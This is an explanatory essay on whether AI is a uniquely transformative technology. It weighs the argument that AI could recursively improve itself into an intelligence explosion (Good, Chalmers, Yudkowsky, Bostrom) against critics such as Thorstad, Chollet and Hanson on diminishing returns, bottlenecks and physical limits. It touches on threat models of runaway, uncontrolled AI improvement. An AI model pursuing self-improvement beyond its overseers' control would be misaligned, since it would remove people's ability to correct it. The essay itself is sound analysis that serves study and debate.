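# Is intelligence a uniquely transformative technology? The argument from AI self-improvement and its critics

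## What the claim says

According to the argument from AI self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) differs in kind from earlier technologies such as steam power, electricity and the computer. The argument combines two claims. The first is that every other technology is a product of intelligence, so a technology that supplies intelligence has a wider reach than any before it. The second is that AI can improve the process by which people improve AI, so progress speeds up further progress. People tend to make both claims together, and critics tend to answer them together, although evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the other.

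The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues that because human intelligence produced everything civilization has to offer, AI can be expected to bring huge benefits. More than 11,000 people have signed it, many of them prominent AI researchers. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) applies the idea to history, arguing that the agricultural and industrial revolutions came largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed by applying their intelligence.

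Every invention needed intelligence, but it also needed materials, tools, time and other people's earlier work. The first claim therefore needs the further premise that intelligence has been scarcer than these other inputs, so that a large new supply of it would make a large difference.

The second claim is about the shape of a curve. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 could grow under three different rules.

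| Yearly gain | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 200 | 300 |
| 10 percent | 259 | 673 |
| 10 percent at first, then two percentage points more each year | 563 | about 15,000 |

Growth of 10 percent a year is ordinary exponential growth. The curve gets steeper, but the doubling time stays at a little over seven years, so this is not acceleration in the sense at issue. When the percentage itself rises, as in the bottom row, the doubling time shrinks from about seven years to under two. This is second-order progress, an improvement in the ability to make improvements. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat steady exponential growth as a knife-edge between two more likely cases. The percentage gain shrinks each year if the feedback is slightly weaker than steady growth requires, and rises if it is slightly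 stronger.

Even a rising growth rate does not show that AI is driving its own progress, because the rise may have an outside cause. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic report that the length of task AI models can reliably complete alone now doubles about every four months, compared with about every seven before. But according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, each year the leading companies were also doubling or tripling their staff and the supply of AI chips was more than tripling, so the trend alone does not show how much of the speedup AI itself caused. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power.

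The statistician I. J. Good joined the two claims in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design still better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote the passage, though Vernor Vinge kept it in his 1993 essay, available online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

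Good's argument depends heavily on his definition of the machine as better than people at *everything*. This means he never has to consider whether a brilliant designer of machines would also be useful in medicine. He also thought that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which overlooks the possibility that each better machine is harder to design than the last.

Good had described a more concrete and slightly more cautious version a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small further percentage of the cost. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected an explosion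 in science to follow, with progress far faster than ever before and medicine making giant strides every month. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. An editor of the volume added, in square brackets, a doubt that much of the later criticism elaborates: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

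### Either claim without the other

AI could have enormous reach even if it never sped up its own development. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, and gives as an early sign a project in which one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek make a more general argument. They argue that fully automating production alone would dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research would hasten the change but might not bring it about by itself. A world where machines do most of the work, but human engineers improve them with increasing difficulty, would confirm the claim that AI has enormous reach and refute the claim that it speeds up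 its own development.

The reverse case depends on a distinction that Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow capabilities, meaning skill at easily checked tasks such as code and mathematics, and broad ones, meaning skill across the work of the whole economy. A computer can quickly check whether a new training method uses less computing power, so AI might get better at finding such methods, and the methods might produce AI that is better still at finding them. This loop could run on narrow skills alone, without AI becoming good at work such as running a hospital. The researchers call their sharp division between the two kinds of skill a strong simplification, and they allow that narrow gains may eventually spill over. More intelligence also cannot remove every delay. Anthropic concedes that it cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

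The two claims are logically independent, but each could help make the other true. If AI proves useful across the economy, the revenue buys more chips, which help to build better AI. If AI becomes good at AI research, the skill may carry over to other sciences, as Anthropic expects. Accepting one claim is therefore some reason to take the other more seriously. But a record score on a coding test does not prove that AI will transform industry, nor does a boom in AI sales prove that AI research has become self-reinforcing.

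### Why people who use the same words disagree

In its broad sense, *recursive self-improvement* means AI contributing to the development of more capable AI, which then contributes more. Favaro and Clark use the term only for the fully automated case, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and they write that this has not happened yet. Cunningham notes that Clark has elsewhere distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity gains compound. People who agree on the facts about present AI research can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

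People may also mean different processes by "recursive self-improvement". A participant in an online discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, called the process easy when AI researchers replace human ones and train a successor from scratch, and hard when a system redesigns itself while keeping its memories and goals. The difference affects the expected speed of improvement. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that a system able to understand and edit its own workings would probably improve very fast, whereas AI researchers studying an opaque model, even a copy of themselves, would get slower feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea to the whole research system, including any people and procedures that train and test the next model, rather than to a single AI agent.

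Technical papers use "self-improvement" in a further sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds that nearly all concern bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test such as a proof checker. Very few concern open-ended improvement, in which the system also revises the standard by which it judges itself. So "self-improving" in a paper's title is weak evidence that anything like Good's process took place.

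*Intelligence explosion* loosely means a very fast rise in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues define it more strictly, as growth without limit in finite time. Equations can behave that way, but physical machines would reach some limit first. A forecaster who rejects the strict version may still expect the loose one. "Singularity" varies even more in meaning. Among the definitions Cunningham gathers, Vinge uses it for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes old models of the world useless, while the economist William Nordhaus uses it for economic growth above 20 percent a year.

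*Transformative AI* is a different kind of term, because it describes an effect without specifying the mechanism. Karnofsky defined it, roughly, as AI that changes civilization at least as much as farming or industrialization did. A longer definition lists several ways to qualify. AI systems might do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a change; they might perform, at a similar cost, the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages; or an AI-centred technology such as surveillance might drive the change directly. None of these requires AI to improve AI. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

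Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to repair the vagueness with three levels, all of which involve change that society cannot in practice reverse:

- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.
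- Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human welfare and progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Whether AI is unique depends on the level of change it brings. If it turns out to resemble electricity, it will be very important but not unique. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreed case in which a single technology caused change at the radical level by itself; clusters of technologies seem to have done so, together with other social changes. They suggest that AI may be an exception because it is less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them, such as language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This is a more modest version of the first claim and is easier to defend.

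### How AI models get better

Whether AI can speed up its own improvement depends on what the improvement consists of. A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust by running a training program over large amounts of text, code, images and other data. The computing power, or *compute*, used in this run is called *training compute*. Developers have built better models by making them larger and training them with more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they have also made large gains by letting models use more compute to work through intermediate steps when answering.

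Better methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, which means that reaching a given capability takes less compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 made it about 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Part of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts gains from algorithms and data together, and calls the usual term a bit of a misnomer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) goes further and credits data with a large fraction of the total, though it relies on experience in the field and gives no detailed evidence. If that is right, a machine that excelled at devising algorithms would still depend on someone or something to produce good data.

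Researchers find better methods largely by training trial models and comparing the results, and they discard most of this work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the human part of the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can contribute to any of these steps, and to any degree, from suggesting a hypothesis to doing the whole job in teams of artificial researchers.

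AI most directly replaces the researchers' labour. It cannot produce new chips just by thinking, although better algorithms get more out of existing chips, and it can generate only some of the data that training needs. Much of the disagreement over the second claim is therefore about what happens when research labour becomes abundant and everything else grows at its own pace. If one of those other inputs is a *bottleneck*, meaning that it limits the whole process however plentiful the rest become, then a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

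Evidence about the reach of intelligence comes from evolution, human history, earlier general-purpose technologies and AI's effect so far on the wider economy. Evidence about self-acceleration comes from growth models, statistical estimates of how much progress a given research effort produces, experiments in which AI does AI research, and observation inside AI companies. Expert forecasts usually depend on a judgement about both. The oldest line of work, in which philosophers asked which premises were missing from Good's three-sentence argument, uses hardly any data.

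## The philosophical arguments for and against runaway improvement

The philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumptions behind Good's single-sentence step from one better machine to an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) rebuilds the argument from numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

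1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

He reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its existing ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban on the research, or a machine's preference not to build a successor. But if AI+ systems lack the ability to design anything much better than themselves, premise 3 is false, whether or not there are defeaters.

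### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers offers two arguments for premise 1. The brain appears to be a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the second argument. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who asks how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did, so its appearance here is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries two years after his original paper.

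The main critics do not object to Premise 1. The philosopher David Thorstad, probably the most thorough of them, grants for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the growth that Good and Chalmers expect afterwards.

Premise 2 rests on the idea of an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, as Chalmers notes, doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation has the same problem, since a more exact simulation of a brain would think no better than the brain itself. Machine learning does seem to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, which is how they build present-day models.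 Someone who accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2 has to believe that human intelligence is at or near the upper limit, which would be a strange coincidence.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument depends most on premise 3, the remaining premise. Suppose people build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, and it designs the next one. For the series to reach AI++, each machine must improve on its designer by at least some fixed ratio. Chalmers derives this from his *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

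Total improvement depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 percent better than the one before, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, as in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, improvement continues forever but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Good's reasoning, that a better designer can design a better machine, holds in both cases, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

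The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it beats its creator by a fixed minimum. That is correct, but it leaves open whether a next generation in this sense will always exist.

Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the thesis. He suggests that small differences in design ability between people can make large differences to what they design, and his example is Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so sceptics can agree that returns were high then. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some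 of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, but they show only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false. Chalmers came to think that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on whether the thesis is true, and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

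He also reports a good parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who pointed out that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody believes this. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the capacity of the human brain eventually limits what any teacher can achieve. A designer of AI, unlike a teacher, can increase the capacity of the thing it is improving. The recursion is the same in both arguments, so if an intelligence explosion is more plausible than a teaching explosion, it must be because of differences like this one.

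It is also unclear what "10 percent more intelligent" means. In an account of a talk by Chalmers, published by the technology think tank IEET, Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, by comparison with humans and mice. But these comparisons only rank minds by intelligence, and the proportionality thesis needs ratios. Chalmers concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps the logarithm of the first, on which it fails.

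Chalmers's best reply is to drop the word "intelligence". He instead considers a specific ability, G, that helps its possessor create systems with more of G, such as programming skill. He then considers an ability people care about, H, such as skill at solving scientific problems. If G amplifies itself, and a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H, then G will explode and H will follow. This version is clearer, and it shows that the argument depends on two separate conditions. Programming skill might amplify itself while the ability to make peace hardly changes. Chalmers calls this a *correlation obstacle*, and it is another form of the gap between narrow and broad capabilities. He suspects that enough abilities will rise together to make an explosion interesting, partly because a system that lacks a skill may still be able to design another system that has it. But he calls the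 degree of correlation an open question.

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it gives only steady exponential growth when every generation takes equally long. Chalmers gets faster growth by adding a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains, so later generations will take less time. Ray Solomonoff had described an extreme version in 1985. If computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and the designers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also shows that growth cannot run to infinity in finite time unless the *generation time*, the time needed to go once round the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs and chip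 factories take time that faster thinking may not remove.

Chalmers himself thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or the machines may decide not to continue. When he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States government would not prevent the creation of AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

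### Reinvesting intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to keep such political questions separate from the technical one. Otherwise, he warned, people dismiss worries about an explosion because regulators would prevent it, then dismiss worries about regulation failing because an explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore asks only about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more mental work an AI can do in return for the mental work it puts into getting more computers, faster computers or better algorithms for thinking.

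Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one. Fermi's pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. With the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not come late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The example shows the difference between the size of a return and the time it takes to arrive, which people who argue about runaway AI often confuse.

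Yudkowsky's own case for a high return goes roughly as follows.

1. People have made all technological progress so far with brains of nearly constant design.
2. They could reinvest the proceeds in tools, schools and larger populations, but not in bigger brains, faster neurons or better basic algorithms of thought.
3. An AI could reinvest in the equivalents of all three.
4. An agent with more ways to reinvest should get higher returns.
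5. So an AI's capability should grow much faster than human capability has.

Critics mostly accept the first two steps. The fourth is plausible, but it supports only the claim that improvement would get faster, and the conclusion requires it to get much faster. To argue for the larger speedup, Yudkowsky relies partly on human evolution and partly on a thought experiment about chips. Human engineers, whose brains run at a constant speed, have for decades doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. He argues that if the engineers thought a thousand times faster, it would be bizarre for chips to keep improving at the old pace, because chip design would have to become harder at exactly the moment when AI took over the work.

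This is a strong argument for some acceleration but a much weaker one for lasting acceleration, which could fade without a sudden jump in difficulty. The work may have been getting harder all along while chip companies hired more and more engineers to keep up. In that case, faster engineers would make the same advances sooner, then slow down as the work became harder still. Yudkowsky accepts that the work might become harder at some later point, but expects large gains before then.

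Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon collected the advantages digital minds would have over human ones in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The three that matter most here are that people can copy a digital mind, run it faster and edit its design. The gain in speed could be very large because, as Yudkowsky points out, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in under 21 hours. Copying may matter sooner, because a copy of a trained system starts with everything the original learned, while every human child has to learn from the beginning.

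These advantages mean that building one capable artificial researcher could quickly lead to a very large research workforce. Chalmers argues that speed and numbers might bring most of an intelligence explosion's effects even if the proportionality thesis fails. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in years. But a larger workforce does not make the problems easier, and extra workers may add little. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI (2017), attributes this to the slowness of human speech and expects machines to combine better. Perhaps they will, but copies with the same training may also share the same blind spots.

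### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the whole dispute into one fraction, which Thorstad quotes and criticises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the AI does the design work itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, then how its intelligence grows depends entirely on recalcitrance.

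| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance ... | Growth in intelligence |
|---|---|
| rises in the same proportion | The same number of units each year |
| stays the same | Exponential, with a constant doubling time |
| falls in inverse proportion | Ever faster, without limit in finite time |

Bostrom's example of explosive growth uses the bottom row, where intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. To motivate it, he supposes that roughly constant human effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If constant effort produces ever larger gains, each added unit of capacity must take less effort than the last.

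Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant and that capacity is not intelligence. Economists estimate that by 2014 it took about 18 times as much research to double the power of chips as it had in 1971. This does little damage to Bostrom's argument, because the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. Each added transistor therefore still took far less research effort, which is nearly what Bostrom assumed. The second objection is more serious, since few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. If a thousandfold rise in transistors produces only a modest rise in intelligence, the effort needed for each unit of intelligence may have been increasing all the time.

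Bostrom also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low once AI approaches human level. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but too modest to support an explosion. For example, a system could learn from the entire Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. Other reasons, such as the possibility that a single software insight separates today's programs from superintelligence, describe what an explosion would be like without giving evidence that one is coming.

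### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's case against runaway improvement begins with the burden of proof. He disputes the strong claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Many quantities accelerate for a while and then level off. In 1960, a model of world population fitted to the accelerating growth of the time predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The United Nations has since projected that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

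The example is a good warning against extending a curve without asking what drives it, but it does not show that the curve was useless while it lasted. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that a model of accelerating growth can fit well over a huge range of capabilities and fail only near some ceiling. Chalmers and Yudkowsky also do name a cause of the growth, so the useful question is how long that cause would keep working.

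Thorstad doubts that runaway improvement would last, because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. An AI might avoid one cause of the decline, since it could master far more existing knowledge than a human specialist can, but the remaining ideas would still be the harder ones to find.

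A defender of the intelligence explosion can accept that new ideas get harder to find. This slows overall progress only if the number of researchers does not grow fast enough to compensate. When AI researchers find a way to run AI more efficiently, the same chips can run more AI researchers. Models that include both effects can produce either a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on which effect is larger. Thorstad notes that many arguments for an explosion already include diminishing research productivity, which he counts as a concession, but this also means that diminishing productivity alone cannot refute them. He also allows that it may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Progress that he would consider short could still be very large by other people's standards.

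His argument from bottlenecks differs in that a single slow step is enough to limit the whole process. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of the time became instantaneous but the rest could not speed up, the process would be only ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating power are all hard to speed up suddenly.

In the MIRI article, Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks limit the gain from faster thinking but disputes how much. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary access to computers, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. That would lose 95 percent of the gain but still compress fifty years of research into one. By the same arithmetic, however, his guess holds only if less than 2 percent of the present work cannot be sped up. If the true figure were 10 percent, the gain would be about tenfold, and if it were 50 percent,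 about twofold. He also expects intelligent agents to find ways around a bottleneck, as the world economy has repeatedly done. The disagreement depends on how much of research consists of thought and how easily more thought can replace the rest.

Of Thorstad's objections, physical limits threaten the argument for runaway improvement the least. He points out that chips overheat if they carry too much power, and that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. These facts rule out endless growth, but they do not show that the ceiling is anywhere near human intelligence. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain gives off about a million times more heat per operation than physics requires at room temperature, and a limit that far away would eventually stop an intelligence explosion but would not prevent one.

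The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in computing power would not produce an intelligence explosion.

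There are two good replies. The first is that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, a fixed difference in Elo points means a fixed chance of winning, wherever the two players are on the scale, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating any given opponent grow exponentially. Nobody has shown which of these measures better represents the ability to design AI. The second reply is that hardware is only one route to improvement. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher and used roughly a fifth of the computing power. Better software had more than made up for weaker hardware. Still, Thorstad fairly challenges anyone who expects intelligence to grow exponentially to name a measure on which it has already done so.

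### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, rejects the idea that intelligence resides in a single brain or machine. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argues that every mind is specialised for a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He also points out that no human has designed an intelligence greater than their own. If superhuman AI is ever built, he argues, civilisation as a whole will build it, using its books, computers and institutions, and a single AI will be no more able than a single person to repeat the achievement.

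He supports this with the careers of very intelligent people. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) reproduces, he claims that people with an IQ of 170 are no more likely to make a great scientific contribution than people with an IQ of 130. He also claims that about 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, yet they haven't changed the world as much as they should have if raw brainpower were the main constraint.

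In his article for MIRI, Yudkowsky answers Chollet point by point. He argues that all human brains have nearly the same size, speed and design, so differences between people reveal little about a mind outside that range, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is a poor guide to what humans can do. He also denies that a mind must inherit its skills from a culture. Human Go players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself for three days, and became far stronger than any human player.

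The example refutes the general rule that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has accumulated, but it may not carry over to AI research. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself at almost no cost, and the rules always settle who has won. But an experiment on a new training method uses scarce computing power, and its result may be hard to interpret. Chollet's claim about surroundings is strongest where improvement depends on slow or expensive interaction with the world.

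Chollet thinks self-improving systems are everywhere. Manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, empires use their armies to conquer the means to raise larger armies, and investors reinvest their profits. None of these has grown without limit because, as he explains in the AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though the later period could build on all the discoveries of the earlier one.

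Both sides claim too much about how self-improving systems grow. Chollet writes that they tend to make linear progress or level off, and Yudkowsky replies in a MIRI article that the growth of the world economy plainly refutes this. That growth has not been linear, but in recent history it has been roughly exponential, which means a constant percentage rate, so it isn't an example of the acceleration Yudkowsky expects from AI either. He broadly accepts Chollet's point about modern science but blames human bureaucracy, which he thinks would not hamper a single unified AI. He may be right, but he gives little evidence, and discoveries becoming harder would also explain the same facts.

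### Accumulated knowledge and old tools

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines could transform the economy but doubts that any one of them could get far ahead of the others. He and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Hanson thinks a capable mind depends mostly on a vast stock of particular knowledge and methods, and less on a few deep insights into how minds work. Many people and organisations build up that stock and trade its parts, so a machine improving itself alone would be competing with the combined efforts of everyone else.

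Today's AI depends on good training data, which fits part of this picture. The best reply is that content is unusually easy to copy once a machine has learned it. A company can copy its first artificial researcher instead of training a second from scratch. If it can keep its models and methods from competitors, the accumulated content may strengthen its lead.

Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky is thus largely about whether the returns go to one system or to the whole economy. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double every month to every year, which would be transformative by any definition. Someone could therefore accept Hanson's view of shared progress and still expect AI to be unlike any earlier technology.

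Magnus Vinding and Ramez Naam share with Chollet the more basic objection that people have always used tools to build better tools. Stone tools helped to make better stone tools, and engineers now design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, since no one could lay out billions of transistors by hand. Computers have therefore been helping to design better computers for decades. The result has been impressive growth but no explosion, and these critics ask why AI should be different.

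One answer is that every earlier loop included people. Software took over chip layout, but human engineers still decided what to build and worked out why designs failed, and they thought no faster than earlier generations had. If the steps in such a loop take equal time, automating half of them can at most double its speed, but automating the last human step removes the limit that people impose. This would explain why decades of better tools produced no explosion and why full automation still might. Critics can reply that the next slowest step would then limit the speed, such as manufacturing chips, waiting for experiments or gathering data. So whether the tool-building objection succeeds depends on the same premise as the argument from bottlenecks, that human thought is the main limit on AI research. Chollet rejects this premise outright, which Yudkowsky finds startling.

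### A question about returns

Most of these disputes are about how much improvement a given amount of research will produce, and how that will change as AI gets better. Chalmers's argument requires each gain in ability to produce a further gain of at least the same proportion. Yudkowsky's requires the return on reinvested thought to stay high, and Bostrom's requires the effort per unit of intelligence to stay constant or fall. Thorstad expects that effort to rise, Chollet expects other inputs to run short, and Hanson expects the return to spread across the economy. These positions are all coherent guesses, and no definition of intelligence will settle which is right.

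Historical comparisons alone do not settle the matter, because each side can find one that supports its view. Yudkowsky lists many. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily as their computing power grew exponentially. World output has grown roughly exponentially. The number of scientific papers doubles every few decades, while the amount of change they bring may have stayed about the same. He concludes that no single law of growth covers all these cases, and that it is a mistake to choose one and declare that AI will resemble it. He recommends working out what causes each curve and building a model that fits them all.

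Some disagreements would remain even if we knew the returns exactly. Skill at AI research might grow explosively while other abilities did not, and governments or companies might deliberately stop the process. But answering the central question requires measurement. Fermi could calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers of uranium because he knew how neutrons behave. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody understood thinking machines well enough to make a similar calculation about them.

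## What evolution and human history show about the power of intelligence

Nobody can yet calculate what a large rise in machine intelligence would do, but biological intelligence rose sharply when humans evolved from apes. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. The difference arose over about five million years, or a few hundred thousand generations, which is a short time for evolution. Yet people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still live much as their ancestors did. Many people infer that a modest improvement in thinking can have enormous effects, and that machines somewhat more intelligent than humans might therefore change the world as much as humans have.

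### From apes to humans

It is doubtful that the improvement was "modest", as this inference assumes, because brain size is a poor measure of how much thinking improved. Yudkowsky believes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, he argues, so humans would have appeared much sooner if an ape's brain had only needed to be bigger. He also thinks that early humans increasingly competed with one another through their brains, so natural selection may have improved human brains far faster than those of other apes. In that case, the mental gap between humans and other apes is very large, and its large effects are less surprising.

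Yudkowsky's argument concerns whether each improvement in human intelligence was harder to achieve than the last. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed an early human to do the same thinking with a smaller brain. If extra thinking had been of little use, people with smaller brains would have had an advantage, because their bodies could have used the saved energy for something else, such as fighting disease. But brains grew larger as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have remained useful enough to justify the energy it required.

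The mathematics of mutation supports the same conclusion. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance and needs about 875 generations. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance falls to 0.06 percent and the time rises to about 87,500 generations. So if the benefit of each improvement had shrunk quickly, the evolution of the brain would have nearly stopped, but Yudkowsky reads the fossil record as showing steady or slightly accelerating growth.

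Natural selection made this progress without becoming more effective at producing designs. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that used its gains to improve itself further should progress faster and faster, provided it was capable enough to begin.

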